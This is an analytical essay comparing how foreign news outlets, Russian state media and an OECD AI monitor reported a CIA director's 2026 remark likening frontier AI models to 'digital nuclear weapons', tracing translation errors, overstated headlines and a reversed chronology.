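Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, covered Ratcliffe's speech as news about AI, while most American outlets covered it as news about the CIA. The AFP report opened with the nuclear comparison, moved on to the June restrictions, and mentioned the CIA's reorganisation briefly near the end. Newspapers in Latin America, Romania and Vietnam printed, translated or rewrote the report, so many readers outside the United States saw the speech presented as a story about who should have access to powerful AI models.

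AFP's English headline, as Digital Journal ran it, is fair to Ratcliffe because it uses the verb "compares". The report's opening sentence, which the Arabic-language technology site Tech Orbit reproduces in English, presents his remark as a "tacit defense" of the "hard line" the administration had recently taken on releasing powerful models. The "tacit defense" is AFP's explanation of why Ratcliffe made the comparison.

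### What "tacit defense" rests on

AFP called the defence "tacit", conceding that Ratcliffe had not openly defended anything. Agency reporters often add this kind of explanation, and readers in Lima or Hanoi who had not followed the events of June would have needed some help. But the explanation is an inference, and the evidence for it is circumstantial.

The timing supports a link between Ratcliffe's speech and the argument about export controls. He spoke on June 30, 18 days after Lutnick's order to Anthropic and only four days after the limited releases of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Reporters will naturally connect those events with a cabinet member's comparison of such models to nuclear weapons. But organisers choose the dates of large conferences long in advance, so although Ratcliffe decided what to say, he probably did not plan to say it during that argument.

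His reference to the president's advisers is better evidence. If senior security and economic officials were discussing frontier models in June, they were very likely discussing the restrictions too. However, Ratcliffe named none of them, and they may not have decided on the licence requirement. Kessler later told Congress that Lutnick's letter had not gone through interagency review.

AFP could have made a stronger case from another part of the speech. Ratcliffe accused adversaries of working to steal American advances and said that Trump and his team were "determined not to let that happen". Lutnick justified the restrictions by citing the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would get hold of the models. Most listeners who accepted that rivals want to steal American technology, and that frontier models have capabilities like those of nuclear weapons, would conclude that the government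 should control who gets the models. Ratcliffe made both claims, several hundred words apart, but never drew that conclusion.

Ratcliffe concluded instead that the CIA should adopt AI quickly, which would be an odd argument for a policy of holding models back. Lutnick also withdrew the controls on the day of the speech, so on AFP's reading Ratcliffe was defending a hard line just as the government was dropping the strictest part of it. That is possible, since officials often justify a policy after ending it, but a reader of AFP's opening sentence would assume that the hard line was still in place.

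AFP's reporters may not have known about the withdrawal when they wrote the report. Their Portuguese text was online before 5 p.m. Washington time and mentions only the partial easing of June 26.

### AFP's Spanish and Portuguese text

The Portuguese text is also more careful about Ratcliffe's motives. Estado de Minas, a newspaper in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, published it in full under AFP's byline as *Chefe da CIA define modelos mais avançados de IA* (2026). AFP wrote that Ratcliffe spoke when the Trump government had made a sharp turn in its AI policy for national security reasons. It mentioned no defence, tacit or otherwise, and did not say whether his remarks and the policy change were connected.

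The policy changed direction between Trump's order of June 2 and Lutnick's letter of June 12. It is better to report that change than what Ratcliffe privately meant to defend, because readers can check only the change against the public record.

AFP may have written an early version with only the timing and added the inference later, or its editors in different languages may have made different choices. The Portuguese text went online at 5:47 p.m. in Brazil, about two hours before Digital Journal posted its English copy, but these times do not show which explanation is right, because an outlet can post a wire report long after the agency sends it.

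Four of the nine paragraphs of the AFP report in Estado de Minas deal with the change in policy and the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. One mentions the CIA's reorganisation, and none mentions faster purchasing, which the American trade press had covered at length. AFP told Brazilian readers that the comparison came from Ratcliffe's conversations with Trump's advisers, and that the government had just restricted models of the kind he was talking about. The reports in The Record and Bloomberg included neither fact.

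AFP's compressed account of the restrictions makes the government look more forceful than it was. AFP wrote that Washington had obliged Anthropic to block access to its two most powerful models, but Lutnick's order concerned only foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by shutting the models down completely. AFP also described the first users of GPT-5.6 as partners authorised by the White House, which is closer to Altman's memo than to OpenAI's public account.

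In a smaller distortion, AFP's Portuguese text describes Ratcliffe as "admitting" that he had met Elon Musk and executives from Amazon, Google and Dell, as if he had said so only under questioning. In the prepared text, he volunteers the information to show an audience of suppliers that the CIA is open to business.

The text also bears on the missing words before "not misplaced". Estado de Minas quotes Ratcliffe as saying that the comparison would not be absurd, "como já mencionamos" ("as we have already mentioned"). Diario Las Américas has the same phrase in Spanish, but this is not independent confirmation. AFP's Portuguese sentence about the shift in Trump's policy matches the Spanish almost word for word, so an AFP translator must have worked from the Spanish or from an original common to both. A mistake in that original would appear in both languages.

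### "Define", "are" and "advocates"

Several Latin American headlines make a stronger claim than the articles below them. Estado de Minas and Jornal de Brasília's *Chefe da CIA define modelos mais avançados de IA* (2026) share a headline in which the head of the CIA "defines" the most advanced AI models as "digital nuclear weapons". Diario Libre's *Jefe de la CIA define los modelos más avanzados de IA* (2026), from the Dominican Republic, has the same headline in Spanish, as does Diario Las Américas in Miami. In Buenos Aires, La Nación's *El jefe de la CIA definió a los modelos más avanzados* (2026) differs mainly in using the past tense.

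Somebody at AFP almost certainly wrote this headline, and editors at five newspapers in four countries kept it. The number of outlets shows how widely AFP's wording spread, but it is not evidence of how Latin American journalists in general understood Ratcliffe.

*Definir* is also milder than the English "define". Spanish and Portuguese journalists use it for almost any pointed description, so "describes as" is often a better translation than "defines as". Ratcliffe himself had talked about how people might "refer to" the models' capabilities. Diario Libre and Estado de Minas both used the right verb, "compared", in the first sentence after the headline.

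Ratcliffe claimed only that it would not be misplaced to liken the models' capabilities to digital nuclear weapons. The headlines omit that reservation and apply the label to the models themselves.

Gestión's *Modelos más avanzados de IA son “armas nucleares digitales”* (2026) has the strongest version of the comparison. Editors at this Peruvian business newspaper replaced AFP's headline with one in which the head of the CIA warns ("alerta") that the most advanced models are digital nuclear weapons. The new headline omits "akin to" and "would not be misplaced".

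"Warns" is also a doubtful description of the speech. Ratcliffe did warn about foreign theft and adversaries who might take over American command systems, but he followed the nuclear comparison with a promise to give CIA officers the best tools available. Gestión used AFP's sentence about the sharp turn in Trump's policy as its subheading, which makes the warning seem to be about the models and the restrictions seem to be a response to it. La Nación used the same material in its subheading without calling the remark a warning.

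Jornal de Brasília kept AFP's headline and added a subheading in which Ratcliffe "defende maior controle sobre modelos de IA" (advocates greater control over AI models). He did not do so in the prepared text, and AFP's Portuguese report in Estado de Minas contains no such statement. The editor may have inferred it from the paragraphs about Anthropic and OpenAI, or may have seen AFP's English version. The Portuguese verb *defender* means both "defend" and "advocate", so a tacit defence of existing restrictions could easily have become a call for more of them.

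Diario Libre made a smaller error in its social media summary, which described the US government as imposing restrictions on companies "such as Anthropic and OpenAI". The government had used export controls only against Anthropic. OpenAI had agreed to a request, although it probably had limited freedom to refuse.

### Brasil 247 and the Argentine defence university

Some Latin American reports came from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, rather than AFP. RT en Español's *Armas nucleares digitales* (2026) presented the phrase as the CIA's own assessment of AI, and RT's Brazilian service was the source for Brasil 247's *Chefe da CIA compara IA ofensiva a “armas nucleares digitais”* (2026).

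The Brazilian news site Brasil 247 correctly wrote that Ratcliffe "compares" AI to digital nuclear weapons, but it misstated which AI he meant. It wrote "offensive AI" in the headline and referred to AI-based tools for cyber attack in the first sentence. Ratcliffe was talking about "these frontier AI models", which are general-purpose products.

Ratcliffe probably had hacking in mind, so Brasil 247's version may be close to his thinking even though it misreports his words. But the change leaves out the difficulty officials faced throughout June, that Fable 5 could help an ordinary programmer and a defender as well as an attacker. If it were a purpose-built cyber weapon, a government could ban its sale and few people would object.

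The rest of the article mixes accurate quotation with Brasil 247's own analysis. Brasil 247 quotes Ratcliffe as saying that AI tools would raise the stakes in the competition with "all of America's adversaries". The remark is not in AFP's Portuguese text, but it matches what he said on stage, according to the Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. Brasil 247 then adds as context, without attributing it to Ratcliffe, that tools able to automate attacks, extend surveillance, manipulate data or speed up military decisions were becoming instruments of power. Ratcliffe had mentioned none of those four uses, but a reader could easily take the list as an explanation of what he meant. Above the article is an AI-generated picture with the description "AI will be an instrument of war".

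The UNDEF note in Argentina came from a different source. It is a Spanish introduction followed by an English article from militaryai.ai, a website about military uses of AI. The article opens with the observation that the United States increasingly treats frontier AI as a strategic asset, with Ratcliffe's comparison as an example.

The Spanish introduction presents this observation as Ratcliffe's reason, saying that he compared AI with nuclear weapons "debido a su carácter de activo estratégico global" ("because of its character as a global strategic asset"). Ratcliffe gave no reason in June. The explanation fits what he said in December about the advantage that nuclear weapons had given the United States, so it may be right, but it was a guess, and the note presents it as part of his remark.

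The note's title goes further and calls AI and nuclear weapons two strategic assets that require control. People who work on defence are used to thinking about nuclear weapons this way because treaties, inspections and export rules have applied to them for decades. Ratcliffe mentioned none of these. If the comparison is about power, it can just as well support a race to build the strongest models, and his next sentences point in that direction.

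The introduction also describes the CIA as reorganising itself, with its "sword and shield", in response to this situation. That is unlikely, because the agency raised the status of its cyber center the previous October, long before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

UNDEF passed on one useful point that the other reports lack. The English article mentions unnamed critics who argued that the restrictions amounted to a licensing system for advanced AI without a formal licensing framework. Their objection resembles the doubts of Mayer Brown's lawyers, and it indicated to Argentine readers that people in the United States disputed the policy. AFP's Portuguese text describes the restrictions but includes no criticism of them.

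### Europe: extreme risk or acceptable risk

On July 2, two European outlets published nearly opposite accounts of Ratcliffe's attitude to risk. The Romanian financial newspaper Bursa wrote in its English section that the CIA had put AI "in the zone of extreme risks". The Italian online newspaper Linkiesta reported in its headline that the head of the CIA had said intelligence services must accept technological risk.

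The Italian headline is much closer to the speech. Ratcliffe used the word "risk" in the prepared text only to promise to "take smart risks" and to dismiss the idea of a risk-free approach to new technology. He never described AI as an extreme risk, and that phrase in Bursa's *Digital nuclear weapons* is the newspaper's own.

Bursa credits AFP, and its first paragraph is a reasonable summary of the agency's report. In the second, Bursa says Ratcliffe argued that the possible effects of AI on national security justify "an unprecedented level of control and surveillance", including control over access to advanced models. That argument would have been the most newsworthy part of the speech, but it is missing from the prepared text, AFP's Portuguese report and the American accounts of the delivered remarks. Like the editor at Jornal de Brasília, Bursa's writer probably presented the government's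 recent actions as Ratcliffe's opinion.

The article shows other signs of hurried rewriting. It quotes Ratcliffe as accusing adversaries of trying to "steal and manipulate America's lead". This wording makes little sense and probably comes from translating the quotation into Romanian and back into English, since the Romanian word *avans* can mean both an advance and a lead. Bursa also mentions the "shield" in Ratcliffe's description of the CIA's reorganisation but omits the sword, which makes the agency appear purely defensive even though it has its own offensive hacking centre. On July 2, Bursa reported that Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public, although Anthropic had restored it the day before.

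Giacomo Bondi's Linkiesta article, *L’intelligence deve accettare il rischio tecnologico, dice il capo della Cia* (2026), has almost nothing in common with AFP's. Bondi led with the CIA's attempt to become less bureaucratic, described the two reorganised offices and explained the new contact point for companies. He did not mention Anthropic, OpenAI or the export controls. His readers therefore got much the same story as readers of the American trade press, which also left these subjects out.

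Bondi translated the comparison well and kept Ratcliffe's caution. In his Italian version, it would not be wrong to "definirli simili ad armi nucleari digitali" (define the models as similar to digital nuclear weapons). He used the Italian form of the verb in AFP's Latin American headlines, but he also kept "similar to". The main problem with those headlines was that they left out any word for similarity.

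He then called the phrase "volutamente forte", or deliberately strong, and read it as a sign that Washington now saw technological competition as a matter of national security and not only of industry. That reading is well founded, since Ratcliffe cited the president's security advisers. "Deliberately strong" is harder to support, because Ratcliffe surrounded his striking image with qualifications that a speaker trying to shock would probably have left out.

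Bondi added two claims that the prepared text does not support. He described the competition as one with China and Russia, although Ratcliffe named China once, as a priority, and mentioned Russia only in connection with its recruits in Ukraine. Bondi also reported that Ratcliffe insisted final decisions must stay with the CIA's officers. Ratcliffe actually said that only people can decide which path to follow, which was vaguer and committed the agency to less.

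Developpez.com, a French-language site for programmers, presented AFP's inference as Ratcliffe's purpose in a headline. According to *Le directeur de la CIA place l'IA avancée au même rang*, Ratcliffe put advanced AI in the same rank as nuclear weapons "afin de défendre" ("in order to defend") the Trump administration's decision to control the most powerful models. The article's summary also describes him as "thus justifying" the tighter controls.

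The French headline follows AFP's English opening closely, so the writer probably had it at hand and dropped "tacit". That word showed that AFP's reporters were interpreting the speech, and without it a French reader would expect Ratcliffe to discuss the controls and argue for them. "In the same rank" is also stronger than "akin to", because things can be alike without being equally dangerous or important. But the summary correctly places the export restrictions before the speech.

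Greek coverage showed a similar split between headline and text when Ratcliffe returned to the subject in December. Enikos called AI a "digital nuclear weapon" in its headline but explained in the article that he was comparing capabilities. The headline also quoted him as saying that whoever wins the technology race will *dominate* the world, although in the quotation below it he said the winner will *lead* the world of tomorrow. Enikos set his remarks beside a warning from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, about the potentially catastrophic consequences of uncontrolled AI development. It also reported that Ratcliffe said final decisions must remain in human hands, which is roughly what Bondi had attributed to him five months before he said it.

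### The OECD's error of sequence

The most serious factual mistake came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international organisation whose members are mostly rich countries. Its online monitor gathers and summarises news reports about AI incidents and hazards. The full headline of the OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* ends with "Prompting US Export Controls", and the summary states that the US government imposed the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "in response" to Ratcliffe's comparison.

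This is impossible because Lutnick imposed the controls on June 12 and Ratcliffe did not speak until June 30. The government withdrew the controls on the day of the speech.

The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, and the error probably comes from the usual structure of news reports. They start with the latest event and give the background further down, so AFP's readers met Ratcliffe's remark first and the June 12 order a few paragraphs later. Although a person who notices the dates will correct the sequence, a summary that follows the paragraphs will put the remark first and may then add a causal link between the two. AFP's phrase "tacit defense" could have made this more likely, since it had already tied the remark to the policy.

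AFP was probably not the summary's only source. It also mentions that the CIA was speeding up its adoption of quantum technology, a detail missing from AFP's Portuguese text but included in the first sentence of Bloomberg's report.

Tech Orbit has a milder case of the same problem. Above AFP's English sentence, the site displays an Arabic summary, also labelled as AI-generated. In the summary, Ratcliffe makes his comparison to defend Trump's strict policy, with no equivalent of "tacit". The summary also adds a "strategic warning" about the spread of AI without oversight, which was not in Ratcliffe's prepared text. Readers who know English can see the discrepancy on the page, but the summary is meant for people who would rather not read the original.

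The OECD says the information in its monitor does not represent its official views, but people consult the monitor because the OECD runs it. A researcher studying why governments restrict AI could record a speech as the trigger for the first export controls on a commercial model, when the trigger was actually a dispute about a jailbreak and foreign access.

The error matters less for the monitor's classification. The monitor classes the entry as a "hazard", meaning that AI could plausibly cause harm but has not yet done so, and that judgement does not depend on which event came first. It does depend on treating an official's comparison and a government's precaution as evidence of danger, although both may be reasonable responses to a danger without measuring it.

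### Lao Động in Vietnam

The Vietnamese daily Lao Động also left out the word "tacit", but its account was more up to date than AFP's. Thanh Hà's *Advanced AI is likened to digital nuclear weapons*, in the newspaper's English edition, opens with a sentence that follows AFP's English opening nearly clause by clause. In it, Ratcliffe compares the models' capabilities with nuclear weapons, "thereby defending" the administration's position on controlling their release. The article does not credit AFP, but the resemblance is too close to be an accident.

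Lao Động then quotes Ratcliffe as saying it "would not be an exaggeration" to consider the models' capabilities as digital nuclear weapons. His own phrase was similar, "not misplaced", but it defended the comparison as suitable. Denying an exaggeration vouches for the scale of the models' power, which he had not clearly done. The quotation also omits "akin to". The wording may have changed twice, first in translation into Vietnamese and again in translation back into English.

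Thanh Hà also left out China. In the speech, Ratcliffe ranked emerging technologies alongside China as the CIA's top priority, and AFP reported it that way. Lao Động gave the technologies alone as his top priority and named no country among the "rivals" trying to steal American technology. The omission makes the speech sound less like part of a contest with a particular country, though it could be ordinary trimming and is not evidence of an editorial policy.

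Thanh Hà's additions are more valuable. She reported Anthropic's June 30 announcement that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. She also attributed the original order to the discovery of loopholes in the safeguards, and mentioned Lutnick's letter of June 26 and Altman's dissatisfaction with the process OpenAI had gone through. AFP's Portuguese report includes none of this. Her explanation of the order is too confident, because officials gave reporters that reason, while Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. But readers at least learn from it that somebody had found a specific problem.

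Thanh Hà opened by saying that Ratcliffe was defending tight control over the release of AI models, but reported a few paragraphs later that the government had removed its tightest control on the same day. Although she did not comment on the tension, her readers had the information they needed to doubt her opening sentence. Bursa's readers did not have that information two days after the speech.

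In the table below, "probably AFP" means that an outlet's wording closely follows AFP's.

| Outlet | Source used | Verb for the comparison | Interpretation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Journal | AFP, in English | "Compares" | Tacit defence of the hard line, in AFP's opening sentence |
| Estado de Minas | AFP, in Portuguese | "Defines" in the headline, "compared" in the text | None beyond the turn in Trump's policy |
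| Diario Libre | AFP, in Spanish | "Defines" in the headline, "compared" in the summary | OpenAI also under government restrictions |
| La Nación | Probably AFP, in Spanish | "Defined" | None beyond the turn in Trump's policy |
| Gestión | AFP, in Spanish | "Are" | A warning |
| Jornal de Brasília | Probably AFP, in Portuguese | "Defines" | Ratcliffe wants greater control |
| Brasil 247 | RT Brasil | "Compares" | The subject is AI for cyber attack |
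| UNDEF | militaryai.ai | "Compared" | AI is a strategic asset that requires control |
| Bursa | AFP | "Can be compared" | Extreme risk justifies unprecedented control |
| Bondi, in Linkiesta | None named | "Define as similar to" | The phrase was deliberately strong |
| *Le directeur de la CIA place l'IA avancée au même rang* | Probably AFP, in English | "Puts in the same rank" | The purpose was to defend the controls |
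| Thanh Hà, in Lao Động | Probably AFP, in English | "Compared" | An open defence of the controls |

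## Coverage in Russia and by Russian state media abroad

Russian outlets' coverage of Ratcliffe's speech depended largely on which wire report they used, and much less on whether they were state-owned. CNews and RT worked from Bloomberg and wrote about the CIA and how war is changing, while SecurityLab worked from AFP and wrote about the US government's control over AI companies.

Two of the four outlets that covered the June speech, Sputnik and RT, belong to the Russian state, and both were addressing readers abroad. Sputnik, part of the state media company Rossiya Segodnya, reported it in Chinese, and the state broadcaster RT reported it in Spanish. The other two, CNews and SecurityLab, are commercial technology sites that publish mainly in Russian.

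### CNews and the hydrogen bomb

CNews published its article on the evening of July 1 and credited Bloomberg in the first sentence. The headline was *Глава ЦРУ сравнил искусственный интеллект с ядерным оружием* ("Head of the CIA compared artificial intelligence with nuclear weapons") (CNews, 2026). "Compared" is accurate, but the headline widens the comparison from frontier models to all AI, as Bloomberg had done.

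CNews was much less careful with the picture, which shows Ivy Mike, the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, carried out by the United States at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific in 1952. Ratcliffe had limited his comparison with "akin to" and "digital", but a photograph of a nuclear explosion can't convey either qualification. It also suggests mass destruction, when he was more likely thinking of hacking or national power. CNews set the same photograph to appear when people share the article, so some readers will have seen only the explosion and the headline.

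CNews also repeated the quotation that Bloomberg had made by joining two distant parts of the speech, and made the joining harder to notice. Bloomberg put "digital nuclear weapons" and "rewriting the reality of conflict" in separate quotation marks, so an alert reader could suspect that they came from different places. CNews first paraphrased them, without quotation marks, as one statement by Ratcliffe that AI has a potential comparable to nuclear weapons and is already changing modern conflicts.

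CNews made a smaller mistake when it reported that Ratcliffe said US intelligence had begun working with American technology giants to adopt neural networks faster. In the prepared text, Ratcliffe talked about improving an existing relationship, and most of the changes he described apply to all kinds of technology.

### SecurityLab on control of developers

SecurityLab, which covers computer security, published *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026) on the morning of July 2. The full headline means "Neural networks equated with the atomic bomb. What American intelligence is really afraid of". "Equated" is stronger than anything Ratcliffe said, and the second sentence suggests a hidden motive, but the article doesn't describe one.

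Alexander Antipov linked to AFP's report and adopted its interpretation, writing that Ratcliffe had "in effect supported" the Trump administration's hard line. "In effect" qualifies the claim much as AFP's "tacit" did, a word several other outlets dropped. But Antipov also wrote that Ratcliffe had linked strict control to the risk of theft. In the prepared text, Ratcliffe mentioned the theft but not control over access to models.

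Antipov also reported Ratcliffe as saying that frontier models already affect "national and economic security", and that intelligence agencies therefore rank new technologies alongside China. The first claim probably comes from the job titles of people Ratcliffe had been talking to, whom reporters quoted him as calling "national security and economic security advisors". The second claim has the order of events wrong, because Ratcliffe said he had set that priority when he became director in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

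Antipov similarly presented the restrictions on Anthropic as the reason for Ratcliffe's position. This explanation is possible, unlike the OECD's, which reversed the order of events, but Ratcliffe did not give the restrictions as his reason.

Antipov's article was more current than some others of the same date. He reported that Fable 5 had returned on July 1, which Bursa's writer missed, and linked to Anthropic's announcement. But he did not report that Lutnick had withdrawn the licence requirement altogether.

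### The de facto licensing argument

That omission matters because the article's subheading says the US authorities have devised "a radical way to subordinate civilian developers". Antipov offers two pieces of support for this: a sentence about critics who consider the restrictions de facto licensing of advanced AI systems, and his description of the arrangement with OpenAI, in which the government checked each customer before the company could give that customer access to GPT-5.6.

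The critics' argument is serious, though Antipov does not spell it out or name anyone who makes it. Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it can sell its product. Congress had passed no licensing law for AI models, but in June both Anthropic and OpenAI needed the government's agreement in practice, and there was no published standard for obtaining it.

"De facto" is almost too weak for Anthropic, because Lutnick's letter imposed an actual licence requirement. The phrase fits OpenAI better, because no rule required the company to cooperate.

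A licensing system is a standing rule for a whole industry. The government had made one order, which lasted 18 days, and one request, which OpenAI satisfied within two weeks. It had not required other developers to apply for anything. The critics' best reply would be that another company with a comparable model would now be foolish to release it without asking first. So "de facto licensing" is a reasonable description of how the two companies had to behave in late June, but it was too early to call it a system.

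The subheading claims much more than the critics did. "Devised" implies a plan, and "subordinate" implies that the government wanted to direct the companies' work. The restrictions determined who could use finished models, not what Anthropic or OpenAI built or how they trained it. Antipov himself wrote that the authorities had hardly explained the details, so he had little basis for a confident statement about their purpose. By the time he published, Lutnick had also given up his strongest instrument. A government seeking control over developers might have done that for tactical reasons, but the article contains no evidence of it.

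The unnamed critics may also be fewer than they seem. The English article that Argentina's defence university (UNDEF) reproduced contains a similar objection about licensing, again without names, and its opening resembles Antipov's. UNDEF's version begins with the United States "increasingly treating" frontier AI as a strategic asset, and Antipov's begins with American authorities increasingly seeing the strongest models as a strategic technology. One writer may have used the other's article, or both may have used a third. Until somebody establishes which, they can't be counted as two independent reports of American criticism. The doubts of Mayer Brown's lawyers are better evidence, because the lawyers signed their names and explained their legal reasoning.

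### Would a Chinese model make the restrictions pointless?

Antipov himself doubted that checking OpenAI's customers would do much for national security, since the Chinese company Zhipu AI had recently released its GLM-5.2 model. He was writing about the arrangement for GPT-5.6, but his objection applies equally to the controls on Anthropic. The United States gains nothing by withholding a capability if a foreign military can get the same one from a Chinese company.

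The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that GLM-5.2 is about as good as the restricted models at the tasks that worried officials, especially finding and exploiting software flaws. Antipov cites no test result or expert opinion on this. A model can do well at ordinary programming but be far behind at breaking into a well-defended system, and the restrictions could still protect whatever lead the American models had.

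In Anthropic's own tests, a different Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find. This supports Antipov's objection as far as the jailbreak is concerned, because the abilities it exposed were already available elsewhere. But the result reveals little about the full range of what Mythos 5 could do without safeguards, which was what officials said they feared.

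One official had told Axios that the government also wanted time to strengthen its own systems, a purpose that a Chinese rival would not necessarily defeat. A delay of a few weeks helps with that if the restricted American model is better than anything an attacker can already get, even if competitors will catch up within months.

Antipov's objection is somewhat at odds with the theft he reports two paragraphs later, because foreign agencies have much less reason to steal American models if an equally good Chinese one is available. He could answer that they might want particular techniques, but as written, his article casts doubt on the American lead that makes the theft worrying.

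Antipov ended the passage by claiming that several think tanks, which he did not name, see the competition between the United States, China and Russia over powerful models as a new level of rivalry. Ratcliffe had not described Russia as a competitor in AI. Antipov, Sputnik and RT all left out the estimate Ratcliffe had cited of Russian recruits' survival at the front. They may have done so for political reasons, or because the estimate has little to do with frontier models.

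### Sputnik's added condition

Sputnik's Chinese report carries a Washington dateline and quotes the delivered remarks in some detail, so its reporter had probably heard the speech or a recording. Yet it changes the nuclear comparison more significantly than any other Russian report, quoting Ratcliffe as saying that *if these capabilities are used improperly*, one could call them comparable to digital nuclear weapons.

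In Sputnik's version, the capabilities resemble digital nuclear weapons only if they are misused. Ratcliffe's prepared text and AFP's quotation don't include that condition. Sputnik's claim is weaker and less controversial, because many people who would reject the original comparison could accept that a powerful hacking tool is dangerous in the wrong hands.

The most likely explanation is a mistranslation of "misplaced". Ratcliffe called the *description* "not misplaced", and a natural Chinese word for "misplaced" in this sense is 不当 (*budang*), meaning improper or inappropriate. Sputnik used this word in its quotation, but applied it to the use of the capabilities. A translator who understood the words but not the sentence structure could easily have made this mistake, especially since Ratcliffe seems to have interrupted himself mid-sentence.

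AFP's Portuguese translator and Thanh Hà also changed "not misplaced", but both kept it as a judgement on the comparison, and neither introduced misuse.

A second error in the same report makes carelessness more plausible. Ratcliffe said that the spread of AI tools would "raise the stakes" in America's competition with its adversaries. Sputnik reported that AI was raising America's *chouma* in competition with other countries. The word literally means gambling chips, which is close to "stakes", but in political writing it usually means bargaining power. Ratcliffe's warning that the contest would become more dangerous therefore reads like a boast that AI strengthens America's position.

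The Chinese version may have been translated from a Russian text rather than directly from Ratcliffe's English. If Sputnik or RIA Novosti published such a text, it would show whether the condition was introduced in the Russian translation or the Chinese one, or whether an editor added it deliberately. Searches found no such text, so the mistranslation remains an inference from the wording.

Sputnik's headline changes the comparison in the other direction by having Ratcliffe say, without any condition, that the White House regards AI as a digital nuclear weapon. The article's first sentence attributes the comparison to "US authorities", and the president's advisers appear only in the quotation. The view therefore sounds more official in the first sentence than in the quotation, and more official still in the headline.

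The headline is partly justified, since many of the president's advisers work at the White House and Sputnik mentioned them, which The Record and Bloomberg had not done. But the word "regards" presents something that officials had found reasonable to say as a settled position.

These changes don't seem to have a consistent slant. The headline makes the American government sound more alarmed about AI, but the condition added to the quotation makes Ratcliffe sound more moderate. An editor who wanted to frighten Chinese readers would have had no reason to add it.

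In the rest of its report, Sputnik briefly describes the CIA's reforms and credits a new department with cutting the time to adopt technology from three years to six months. In the prepared text, Ratcliffe instead credited the new purchasing framework and procurement executive. Sputnik did not mention Anthropic, OpenAI or the export controls.

### RT's "new weapons"

RT en Español published its article for Spanish speakers outside Russia on July 1, and took its account of the speech largely from Bloomberg. The opening sentence reports Ratcliffe as saying that AI tools have capabilities *comparable* to "digital nuclear weapons". This is more accurate than many of the headlines in Latin America, because it mentions capabilities and makes clear that he was drawing a comparison.

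Two paragraphs later, RT drops the comparison, writing that Ratcliffe warned that the United States must act quickly because "las nuevas armas" ("the new weapons") are redefining the reality of conflicts. Bloomberg's verb, "likening", had marked the weapons as a figure of speech, but a reader of RT's version would take them for real weapons already in use. The subheading above the article correctly refers to new *technologies* redefining conflicts.

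RT also mistranslated "raise the stakes". In its Spanish quotation, AI tools will increase "competitiveness" in America's rivalry with its adversaries, which sounds like a remark about business. CNews translated the phrase correctly into Russian.

RT's report differed most clearly from the Latin American reports based on AFP in the background it included. Estado de Minas and others reported the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, which RT left out. RT ended instead with a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that cyber warfare could become a critical threat within months. Below its article, Sputnik also linked to its own report of that warning.

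The Five Eyes warning is relevant because hacking is probably what alarmed the officials Ratcliffe spoke to. But Gestión and Diario Libre, despite their cruder headlines, told readers more about what the US government had just done.

RT probably left out the June controls because Bloomberg's report, as reprinted by Insurance Journal, did not mention them either, rather than to play down American caution. RT also embedded the CIA's own X post about the speech, so its readers could see what the agency chose to emphasize. The post lists faster purchases, wider use of AI, easier access for companies and a new directorate, but not the nuclear comparison.

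RT repeated Ratcliffe's accusation that rival nations steal American advances without comment, even though Russia is an obvious candidate for one of those rivals. The Spanish article does not contain the phrase "offensive AI", which Brasil 247 used in a report taken from RT's Brazilian service, so either that service or Brasil 247 must have introduced it.

### Russian reports after the summer

The June coverage discussed here includes nothing from TASS, RIA Novosti or Kommersant, and no reply from a Russian official. A search of those outlets' archives and of Russian government statements might well find coverage or a reply.

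The comparison of AI to nuclear weapons was familiar enough in Russia by the autumn. On October 19 the website of the state television programme Vesti reported an interview with Alexei Raevsky, head of the Russian security company Zecurion. In *Эксперт высказался о преимуществах ИИ, сравнимых с ядерной бомбой* (Vesti, 2026), he compared the geopolitical advantage from AI with that of the nuclear bomb some 70 years ago, adding that whoever has it is ahead. Raevsky was commenting on other news, about AI as a threat to humanity and malicious bots in household appliances, so his remark is not evidence that Ratcliffe's phrase had caught on. But he used the comparison to mean national power, seven weeks before Ratcliffe explained it that way.

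Interfax, a private Russian news agency, covered that later explanation on December 6, the day after Ratcliffe spoke at the Reagan forum. Its headline, *Директор ЦРУ сравнил лидерство в ИИ с обладанием ядерным оружием* (Interfax, 2026), compares *leadership* in AI with *possession* of nuclear weapons. This is more exact than most of the June headlines because it makes clear that the subject is the advantage a country gets rather than a new kind of bomb.

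Interfax quotes Ratcliffe more bluntly than the Greek report by Enikos does. In its Russian version, he says that being the first country to use nuclear weapons allowed the United States to "dictate" much of what happened in the world for over 75 years, and that the winner of today's technological race will "rule" the world tomorrow. Enikos has "lead" instead of "rule". The difference matters to readers in Moscow because a country can accept another's lead more easily than its rule. Ratcliffe's original English is needed to tell whether Interfax hardened the remark or Enikos softened it.

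In the article, Interfax linked to its November 26 report that President Vladimir Putin had called for preventing the use of AI against Russia's interests. Putin spoke more than a week before the Reagan forum, so he was not responding to Ratcliffe's remarks there, and Interfax did not present his call as a reply to the June speech.

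## The AI workers' letter and the articles that paired it with the remark

On July 28, four weeks after Ratcliffe's speech, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to help create the means to slow AI development. The letter and Ratcliffe's nuclear comparison both treat frontier AI as dangerous, but searches in English, Spanish, Vietnamese and Russian found no article that paired them. The searches did not cover Portuguese, French or Italian, which several outlets used to report the speech, so such an article may well exist.

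### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) started from the AI companies' own belief that they may be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do the work of the people who now improve them. Each better system could then help build the next one, and nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress. The signatories saw "a real risk" that capabilities would grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

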